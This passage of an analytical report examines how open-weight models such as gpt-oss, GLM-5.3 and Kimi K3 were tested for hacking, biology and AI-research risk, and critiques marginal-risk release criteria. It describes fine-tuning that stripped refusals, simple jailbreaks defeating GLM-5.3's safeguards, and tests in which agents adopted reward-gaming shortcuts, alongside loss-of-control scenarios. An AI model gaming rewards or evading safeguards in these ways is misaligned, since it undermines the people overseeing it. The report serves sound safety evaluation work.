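| OpenAI PRs | The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini |
| PaperBench | o3 and o4-mini scored highest |

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its "indicative thresholds" for High capability in self-improvement. For one of its biology tests, it gave the threshold as 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It gave no equivalent figure for the self-improvement tests, so readers can see that gpt-oss did somewhat worse than o3, but not how far either model was from the mid-career engineering assistant in OpenAI's definition of High.

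The SWE-bench scores also separate the models poorly. One gpt-oss model is nearly six times the size of the other, but their scores differ by only 1.7 points. With 477 problems, a score near 62% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so luck could easily explain the gap. At the medium reasoning setting, the smaller model scored slightly higher, 53.2% to 52.6%. Either size adds little to this kind of coding, or the test is too imprecise to measure what it adds.

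The reasoning setting made much more difference. Moving from low to high raised gpt-oss-120b from 47.9% to 62.4%.

### Retraining for biology and cybersecurity

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning test, called malicious fine-tuning. The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could substantially retrain gpt-oss itself. The team then took the attacker's role, using the reinforcement learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

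OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A developer that tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to answer the questions.

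For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, answer specialist questions and find errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a terminal, standard security tools and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

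The retrained biology model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others, and it was worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. Existing open models scored close to it on most biology tests. On professional hacking challenges, retraining improved the score slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

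OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, concluded that the retrained versions of gpt-oss were also below High.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might do better. Their training sets were fairly small, and their agents used simple tools. Other research had found that agents perform better when one of them tracks the work and delegates parts of it to others.

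### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. Seventeen of the recommendations came from METR (2025), which asked OpenAI, among other things, to:

- recheck its results on a benchmark about laboratory procedures, and train the model on more data of that kind;
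- show how scores changed with more computing at the time of use;
- state what skills, data and computing power it assumed an attacker would have;
- separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability.

OpenAI did these things, but it did not publish the clear criteria METR had also requested for deciding that a model has reached High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal or explain them, or describe how it had registered them. METR therefore counts that request as only partly met.

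METR's review covered experiments on biology and cybersecurity, not self-improvement. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft from its account, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

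OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. This further limit matters more for AI research than it did for biology. A group trying to make a pathogen may well have a small computing budget, but the recipients most likely to gain from a model's research ability, such as a state with large data centres, could spend far more than a few million dollars on retraining.

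Outside reactions were mostly favorable. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who credited OpenAI for retraining the model and for saying which recommendations it had rejected. Adler also recalled that OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models and later dropped the promise. Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests and thought the release made people safer on balance, but he saw about a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would look High in hindsight.

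### Should OpenAI have retrained the model for AI research?

In the model card, OpenAI repeats its position that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", but it made an exception for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues say that gpt-oss was not close to High and incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to increase such agentic abilities substantially. In an appendix, they add that the model had already trained on many software and research problems, so little hidden ability was left to draw out.

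The claim that gpt-oss-120b was not close to High has held up reasonably well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement as of July 2026, although OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity. If these much newer models fell short, gpt-oss-120b was almost certainly far below the level OpenAI had in mind. But OpenAI was judging its own models against a threshold that it has not expressed as a score. If it applied the definition too leniently, it would have reached the same conclusion about both generations.

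The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the model card. It names five self-improvement tests, including one made of freelance programming jobs and another of interview questions for OpenAI research engineers. It says OpenAI ran them on both the released model and a version without refusals, but the card has results for only three, all from the default model. Removing refusals would probably have changed the results little, since models rarely refuse to help with ordinary programming.

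It is less clear whether fine-tuning could have improved gpt-oss's research ability. The closest evidence is the hacking experiment, because hacking and AI research both require an agent that can use a computer for a long time without losing track of its task. Most of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. The model waited on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early. It had already been trained extensively to avoid such mistakes, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more hacking practice did not fix them. They also trained it on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, which did not help.

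Commercial incentives also support OpenAI's expectation. Developers filter out dangerous biology and train models to refuse questions about it, so an attacker may find easy gains by reversing either step. In the biology experiment, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Developers don't hold back programming ability in this way, and OpenAI would presumably have used any easy method of increasing it before the release.

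But hacking is a poor guide to how much training material an AI researcher could obtain. OpenAI had 264 hacking challenges to train on, whereas Ahmad and colleagues later published more than 200,000 records of software agents at work. Training on such records raised the score of their student model, a Qwen model, by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified. The student had started above 50%, which suggests that its developer had already trained it for this work, much as OpenAI had trained gpt-oss.

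If gpt-oss-120b had gained the same ten points, it would have scored about 72%, more than o3. The gain might well have been smaller, because gpt-oss-120b started from a higher score and had been trained differently. None of these experiments measured whether retraining makes a model better at choosing research questions or interpreting results, but they are evidence against the assumption that incremental fine-tuning adds little to agentic ability in general.

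Better teacher models also become available after a release. In August 2025, OpenAI could train gpt-oss on records from a precursor of o3. A year later, anyone could use open-weight teachers such as Kimi K3. So even if OpenAI was right that little hidden ability remained on release day, that estimate was soon out of date.

### Why repeated attempts matter more in research

The self-improvement tests mostly measured success in a single attempt. Wallace and colleagues did examine repeated attempts in hacking, and they estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

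1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*),

where *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and *α* allows for the model repeating its mistakes. If *p* is 10% and every attempt is independent (*α* = 1), ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time. If *α* is 0.5, the figure is only 28%.

They estimated from their data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They pointed out that this many attempts would probably deter an intruder who needs to stay unnoticed on someone else's computers.

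AI research has no such deterrent. Someone trying to make a training program run faster can fail 366 times on their own machines and use up only computing power. Single-attempt scores therefore understate what a patient recipient could get from the model in the parts of research that a program can check.

OpenAI also did not test how useful the model would be as a teacher for other models. Mowshowitz objected at the time that the model card did not mention distillation, which he considered the main practical downside of the release. He expected Chinese developers to train on gpt-oss's visible reasoning and to work out some of OpenAI's methods from it. Nvidia later used gpt-oss-120b as a teacher, which confirms his general point but not his prediction about Chinese developers. A model can help people build better models without being a good researcher, and none of the three tests would have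 detected that.

### Later findings about the benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier coding ability. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) cites the post explaining this decision, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

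The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems. If gpt-oss-120b failed all of them, its 62.4% score would mean it solved about 75% of the sound problems. Prior exposure would have the opposite effect, because a model that remembers a repair looks more capable than it is. Nobody can tell from the published score which error was larger for gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is probably more reliable than the score, since both models faced the same faulty tests. But they may not have seen the same problems in training, which could affect the gap of about seven points between them. The faulty tests are a bigger problem for any threshold set as a score on this benchmark. With one problem in six unreliable, they could keep a model below a limit of, say, 85%.

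OpenAI PRs avoids some of this trouble because the code is private, but outsiders can't rerun the test or inspect it for similar faults. PaperBench is public, but its papers appeared at a 2024 conference, and gpt-oss's training data runs to June 2024, so the data may have included some of them. Training on a paper doesn't give the model working code, but it makes reproducing the result weaker evidence that the model can do research on something new.

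### A test for a model near the threshold

The evidence shows only that gpt-oss, as released, was no better than o3 or o4-mini at the measured tasks. OpenAI considered models at that level well below its High threshold. OpenAI has since published two more open-weight language models, gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes. They specialize in safety classification, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*. That specialization is unlikely to make them better at research. The 2025 tests would be a poor template for testing a general-purpose open model that came close to the High threshold.

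Such a model would need its own retraining experiment. The developer could reward it for solving large numbers of programming and research problems, train it on records from the strongest teachers available, and have several copies divide the work. The budget should match what a rich recipient might spend. Reviewers would need permission to examine this part of the testing and more than 14 business days to act on what they found.

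Some of the problems should take days. For example, the tester could give the model an unpublished question and a fixed amount of compute for experiments, then see whether it chooses useful experiments and detects wrong results. Testing existing models with the same compute and retraining would show how much of the success is new. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models in their biology comparison, and they warn that this led them to underestimate what those models could do.

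The developer should also decide in advance what result would stop the release, and leave some margin for later improvements. Suppose the threshold is 80% on a reliable set of research tasks, and the model scores 65% as built and 71% after the developer's best retraining. If outsiders have typically added another ten points to similar models within a year, this one could reach 81% after its weights are already public.

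The experiment would be expensive, and if it succeeded, the developer would have a model that was better at AI research than the one it planned to publish. It would then have a strong commercial reason to use the better model itself, and perhaps to put the same training into its next release.

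## Checks on other open releases and the measured research ability of open models

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, and the best-documented safety checks on them dealt with hacking, not AI research. Evidence about research ability comes mostly from benchmarks, along with a claim by the Chinese developer MiniMax that one of its models helped develop itself. The open models come fairly close to closed ones at engineering tasks with a clear score, but are further behind at long tasks and at finding mistakes in other people's research.

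### The delayed releases of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen reported that the company planned to publish them about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

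The worry about Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Z.ai also said only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. It can't enforce this on downloaded copies unless the published version lacks those abilities.

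Moonshot AI left a similar gap before publishing Kimi K3's weights. It offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models, used the time to evaluate it jointly. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, covers only hacking. It reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

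A developer that publishes nothing about a model's research ability may still have tested it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers currently have little incentive to disclose how they manage the risks of open weights.

### What Anthropic measured in GLM-5.3

In late September 2026, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests covered whether the model could build exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system, and how well its safeguards held up. Simple techniques got around the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

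*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the exploit results. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, did so in 56. This small difference could easily be due to chance. On 100 tasks from an Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while the earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

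Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, in its own assessment published twelve days earlier.

These tests are weak evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. The most relevant result is probably an exploit that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built from public information about two known flaws. The model worked for eight hours with 20 minutes of human attention, and the run cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A model that can work for that long with so little supervision would be useful in a research laboratory too. However, a model can tell when an exploit works. Success is harder to judge in research, where a faulty comparison can make an idea appear to work and nobody may notice until much later. Z.ai had also trained this family of models to code and to hack, and skill at hacking might not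 carry over to choosing experiments.

### How Concordia AI and Z.ai treat AI research

Z.ai and Concordia AI published guidance for open releases in November 2026, after the release of GLM-5.3. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning, even if the released version seems harmless. They call adversarial fine-tuning tests necessary before release. For AI research, this would be stricter than OpenAI's checks on gpt-oss, which included no such test in that area.

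A developer following the guidance considers how capable the model is, who might misuse it and under what conditions people will run it. It then judges whether these together outpace society's ability to withstand the harm. The outcome is one of three zones:

- green, where the developer publishes the weights;
- yellow, where it releases them in stages or only to approved users;
- red, where it suspends the release.

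Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release.

The guidance mentions AI research only as a benefit of open weights, which let less wealthy researchers build on existing systems, study how models work internally and check developers' claims. It leaves out loss-of-control risks because, it says, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes them worse than proprietary release does. It says it will add them if such evidence appears.

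This omission may not matter much for models that can't yet do most of a researcher's job. It is harder to defend for models that can, because if a model started to go wrong while working on its successor, the developer would need the controls that Tse and colleagues say it loses on release. That is a good reason to expect open release to increase the risk, even if nobody has measured by how much.

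It is also unclear what society's ability to withstand harm would mean for AI research. People can respond to hacking by repairing the software, and defenders can use the same weights to find flaws first. But a developer assessing the harm from automated AI research would have to judge society's defences against models that don't exist yet.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of "uncontrolled AI R&D"

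The guidance is a companion to a broader framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, which sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. The laboratory has published two rounds of tests based on the framework, both with a category called "uncontrolled AI R&D". In the first round, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that no model had crossed the yellow line in that category.

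The second round appeared in February 2026 under the same title. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, selected seven open-weight models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and Google's Gemma 3, and six closed ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests in the AI research category look for bad behaviour in models that work on AI or change themselves:

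- Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to pursue its developer's goal during development while secretly pursuing another.
- "Misevolution" means that an agent gets less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. For example, it may remember a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, or reuse a tool that contains malicious code.
- A third experiment watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to see whether what they read there made them less safe.

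Liu and colleagues found that agents took such shortcuts and reused unsafe tools often enough to matter, and that reminding them to be careful protected against this only superficially. Agents did not seem to become less safe after spending time on Moltbook.

The three experiments don't measure a model's research ability. A model could behave perfectly in all of them and still double the pace of a hostile laboratory's research, because it would be doing what its users asked. The results are more useful for judging what might happen to a careless user who lets an agent rewrite its own tools.

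In the same report's hacking tests, models often solved a challenge on the first try, but if that failed, they typically couldn't find the error or switch to another approach. They consistently failed challenges that needed long planning. OpenAI had seen similar failures when it retrained gpt-oss for hacking. Researchers often have to recover from failed attempts, so the same weakness would be serious in an AI researcher. But the report's tests ended on 31 January 2026, months before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out, and newer models may recover better.

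### MiniMax M2.7 and its own development

MiniMax announced M2.7 on 18 March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The company calls it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution", and repeats the phrase on its download page for the weights. The details in MiniMax's announcement are more modest than the phrase suggests.

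MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of the everyday workflow in its reinforcement learning team. In this workflow, a researcher discusses an idea with an agent, which then searches the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes bugs. People step in for critical decisions. If the figure means 30% to 50% of the researchers' time, the team's output can grow by a factor of at most 1.4 (1/0.7) to 2 (1/0.5), because people still have to do the rest. MiniMax does not explain how it measured the share.

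In another exercise, M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's programming performance. Each round, it analyzed the failures, changed the scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), reran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for how the model selects words, wrote more specific instructions and added a check for endless loops. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

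This exercise is a long way from recursive self-improvement because M2.7 did not retrain any weights. But that also means someone who downloads a model could do the same thing with fairly few chips.

Some of the 30% may also be luck. Suppose the tests consist of 200 tasks, and the model has an even chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of its score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If M2.7 tried 100 changes that made no real difference, the best of them would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 59% instead of 50%, which would look like an 18% improvement. A developer can rule this out by testing the final version on tasks that weren't used to choose it. MiniMax doesn't say whether it did this, or how many tasks it used.

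MiniMax also tested M2.7 on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions published by OpenAI that can each run on a single modest chip. In each of three 24-hour runs, M2.7 kept notes on its progress and criticised its own results after every round. Its best run earned nine gold medals, five silver and one bronze.

MiniMax names no outside reviewer for any of these claims, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* hedges them with "reportedly". Outsiders could repeat the MLE-bench runs, since the competitions and the weights are public, but they can't repeat the internal tests or check the 30% to 50% figure.

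### Comparisons with closed models

| Test | Task | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite | Win medals in 22 small machine learning competitions | MiniMax M2.7 66.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 75.7%, GPT-5.4 71.2% |
| FrontierSWE | Complete difficult software projects | GLM-5.3 78% | Claude Fable 5 88% |
| MathErrataBench | Find known errors in mathematics papers | GLM-5.3 51.5%, Kimi K3 48.8% | GPT-6 Astra 77.4% |
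| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | Kimi K3 17 steps on average | Most capable US models 28.5 steps on average |

The MLE-bench figures are MiniMax's own. M2.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by about two competitions out of 22. These competitions cover most of the steps in a machine learning project, but someone else has already chosen the problem, collected the data and decided how to score the answers.

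KrASIA reported the FrontierSWE results as early independent evidence that GLM-5.3's progress in coding was real. The percentages are "dominance" scores, which seem to measure the share of other entries a model beats on an average project. GLM-5.3 ranked second overall, so on this test an open model had nearly caught up with the leader.

GLM-5.3 was much further behind at checking research. The Institute of Foundation Models ran MathErrataBench for its *K2-Horizon* report. The institute publishes open-weight models itself, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad. GPT-6 Astra found 555 of the known errors, and GLM-5.3 found about 370. The gap was much smaller for the 47 serious errors, where Astra found 45 and GLM-5.3 found 42. Kimi K3 found only 32 of these. GLM-5.3 caught 37% of the mistakes in algorithms and 57% of those in formal results.

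Open-weight models find more errors when their answers are combined. The six in the test found 526 different errors between them, almost as many as Astra found alone. But their false alarms add up too, and somebody would have to sort through them.

Skill at hacking is evidently a poor guide to this kind of ability. Kimi K3 found nearly as many mathematical errors as GLM-5.3. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, it produced no exploits that would let an attacker run any code they chose, while the most capable models produced 20 on average.

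Published tests of open models on AI research itself are scarcer and older. According to PulseAugur's AI-written summary of METR's evaluations of DeepSeek models, DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as GPT-4o on AI research tasks. The summary also rates the earlier DeepSeek-V3 as level with Claude 3 Opus on those tasks and with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general autonomous work. If the summary is accurate, V3 was further behind in AI research than in other long tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that eleven months after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models, no open model had matched them on WeirdML, the set of small machine learning problems mentioned earlier. Both findings concern models from 2025 or before, so they can't show how Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would perform.

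### Long tasks and repeated attempts

Open models seem to fall further behind closed models as tasks get longer. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow hacking tasks. On simulated network attacks that take many steps, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was three months older. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The simulation has no active defenders, which makes it easier than a real attack but probably doesn't affect the comparison between models.

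METR's time horizons would be a better measure of performance on long tasks in general, but they cover few open models. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. The forum user louismegatron noted that the data for METR's current set of tasks included no Chinese models. The data for the older set included DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

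From the older data, louismegatron argued that Chinese models could match the best American ones simply by trying each task twice, and would still be cheaper. If an open model solves a task with probability *p* and a closed model with probability *q*, the number of attempts the open model needs is

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 40% and *q* = 64%, the formula gives exactly two attempts, but it assumes that attempts are independent. With the correction for repeated mistakes that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss, and *α* = 0.5, the open model would need four. As with gpt-oss, repeated attempts help mainly where a program can check the answer, and they don't help if the open model can't do the task at all.

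## Whether a release advances the open frontier

A developer can also judge the risk of a release by comparing the new model with those people can already download. The open frontier is the highest level of a given ability among models with public weights. If the new model is no better than that, publishing it gives a hostile group little it couldn't already get. On this criterion, a release is risky only to the extent that the new model exceeds the open frontier.

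As a formula, the advance is

max(0, *N* − *F*),

where *N* is the new model's score on a test of the ability and *F* is the best score of any model already public. If the new model scores 60 and the best public models score 57 and 52, the advance is 3. If the new model scores 55, the advance is zero. A very capable model can therefore pass if an equally capable one is already public. The scores should reflect what recipients could get out of each model with tools and further training, and each ability needs its own comparison.

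### Origins in the debate on marginal risk

The criterion grew out of a debate in 2023 and 2024 about how to govern open models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) noted that the cost of matching a leading model falls quickly. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, but by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000.

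Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), wanted the debate to focus on marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They found that past studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, mostly did not clearly assess how much risk open models added. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases, such as using models to find software flaws automatically. They expected such judgements to change as models improved, and the one about software flaws is out of date now that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits.

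A baseline that includes closed models can make an open release look safer than it would if compared with open models alone. For models that can automate AI research, the open frontier is the better baseline, because the host of a closed model can still cut off a customer's access.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they use a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or one that includes the riskiest models already available. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count models that competitors have yet to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

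### The biology comparison for gpt-oss

After concluding that the retrained gpt-oss-120b fell short of High capability in biology, OpenAI asked, as a second test, whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI relied more on this kind of comparison than in earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public.

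OpenAI's main comparison was at first with DeepSeek R1-0528. It added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 after they came out partway through the testing.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against open models | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | About level with Kimi K2 | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, which all models beat; 80% for the experts' consensus, which none beat |
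| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory procedures) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | 42% for the median expert, which no model reached |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three | About 20%, which retrained gpt-oss beat |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | Clearly better than all three | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile, which no model reached |
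| Four tests by SecureBio | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on average | Not used in the comparison |

OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the open frontier because an existing open model came close on most of the tests, even without retraining. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more cautious and said the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

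Whether gpt-oss advanced the open frontier depended partly on timing. SecureBio finished its analysis before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and found gpt-oss ahead of the best open model it tested. OpenAI later compared gpt-oss with those two models and found that they had caught up. A few weeks earlier, gpt-oss might have counted as an advance. The criterion should work this way, since a release adds less once others have caught up, but it means that whether a model passes depends partly on which other models are available.

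The conditions were also unequal, since on the long-form questions, for instance, gpt-oss could browse the web and its open rivals could not. This probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was, so the error was on the cautious side. Small differences in score mean little in any case. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the final version, ranks o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives o3 a lead of 1.2 points.

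The TroubleshootingBench result is awkward for OpenAI. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online, then introduced errors for the models to find. In early experiments, OpenAI had found that models were furthest from expert level at correcting procedures. If this skill is what holds an attacker back, gpt-oss's clear lead on it could matter more than its being level with other models on the rest. OpenAI could reasonably reply that gpt-oss was still worse at it than a good expert, but that is an argument about the model's absolute ability rather than about the open frontier.

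### What the comparison would need for AI research

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyze the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyze the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against.
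6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Comparing scores helps only with the fourth. For AI research, a developer would also have to explain who might use the model, what they might build with it, and what could protect people from the result.

Model scores are hard to compare because developers have no agreed set of AI research tests. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench Lite each cover part of the work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability. The best open model also varies by test. GLM-5.3 was better than Kimi K3 at finding serious errors in mathematics papers, but Kimi K3 could be better at running experiments.

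A new model that is no better than existing open models will often lead on at least one test by luck. If it and three existing models are equally likely to come first on any test, its chance of coming first on at least one of five independent tests is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. A developer should therefore decide before testing which tests matter most and how large a lead would count as an advance.

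The size of the lead can also depend on compute. Suppose the best open model solves 30% of a set of research tasks with $10 of compute per task and 50% with $1,000, while the new model solves 45% and 52%. The new model is 15 points ahead for a start-up that can spend only $10 per task, but 2 points ahead for a state that can spend $1,000. Another model might have a larger lead at the higher budget. A fair comparison would test several budgets and give every model the same tools and retraining. This would be expensive for models as large as Kimi K3, and even in 2025 OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to retrain every comparison model.

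The next step is to estimate how much risk a lead in test scores adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends measuring added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Similarly, a model that makes a large rival developer 10% faster could add more to AI progress than one that makes a student ten times as fast.

Some of the risk may have no baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally prefers using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI that escapes control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense. AI research automation involves both kinds of danger. People were improving AI systems long before models could help, so a developer can measure how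 much a model speeds them up. But recursive self-improvement has no precedent. If no public model can sustain it yet, the first one that can would add the entire risk, even if it scored only one point above the open frontier.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and developers treat a lead of up to 2 points as insignificant. Ten releases follow, each 1.5 points above the best open model at the time. Each lead counts as insignificant, but together the releases raise the open frontier to 165. That 15-point rise equals about a year of frontier progress at the recent rate.

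The main objection to the criterion is that many small additions can lead people to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it "bad risk management policy" to make open releases depend on such comparisons. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning about their own method and say developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of releases pushes the open frontier to High or Critical without any obvious jump.

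A developer could deliberately exploit the criterion. If its new model is 6 points above the open frontier, it could publish three weaker versions first, each 1.5 points better than the last, and release the full model a few weeks later. Every release would pass, because the criterion limits the size of each step but not how quickly the steps follow one another. Defenders may therefore have no more time to prepare than if the developer had released the full model at once.

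A developer might answer that its own 1.5 points made little difference, and it would often be right, but every developer can say the same. Suppose three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe, similar to an example in the discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With one developer removed, it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points, although each is extremely dangerous.

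The answer also leaves out how one release can lead to others under this criterion. Each published model raises the baseline for the next developer, who may then publish something stronger. If others follow the same rule, the first of the ten releases adds 1.5 points directly and makes the other 13.5 easier to justify. Some of the later releases would have happened anyway, but a full estimate of marginal risk should include the ones that would not.

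### Fixed baselines, ceilings and budgets

Several other rules would stop or slow the ten releases. The limits in the table are arbitrary.

| Rule | Releases that pass | Open frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 points above the current open frontier | All ten | 165 |
| At most 6 points above the open frontier on a fixed date | The first four | 156 |
| No open model above 160 | The first six | 159 |
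| At most 5 points of advance a year, for all developers together | The first three in the first year | 154.5 after one year |

A fixed baseline plus a margin is equivalent to a ceiling, in this case 156, though people justify the two differently. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement has a fixed baseline because it compares a model's help with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024.

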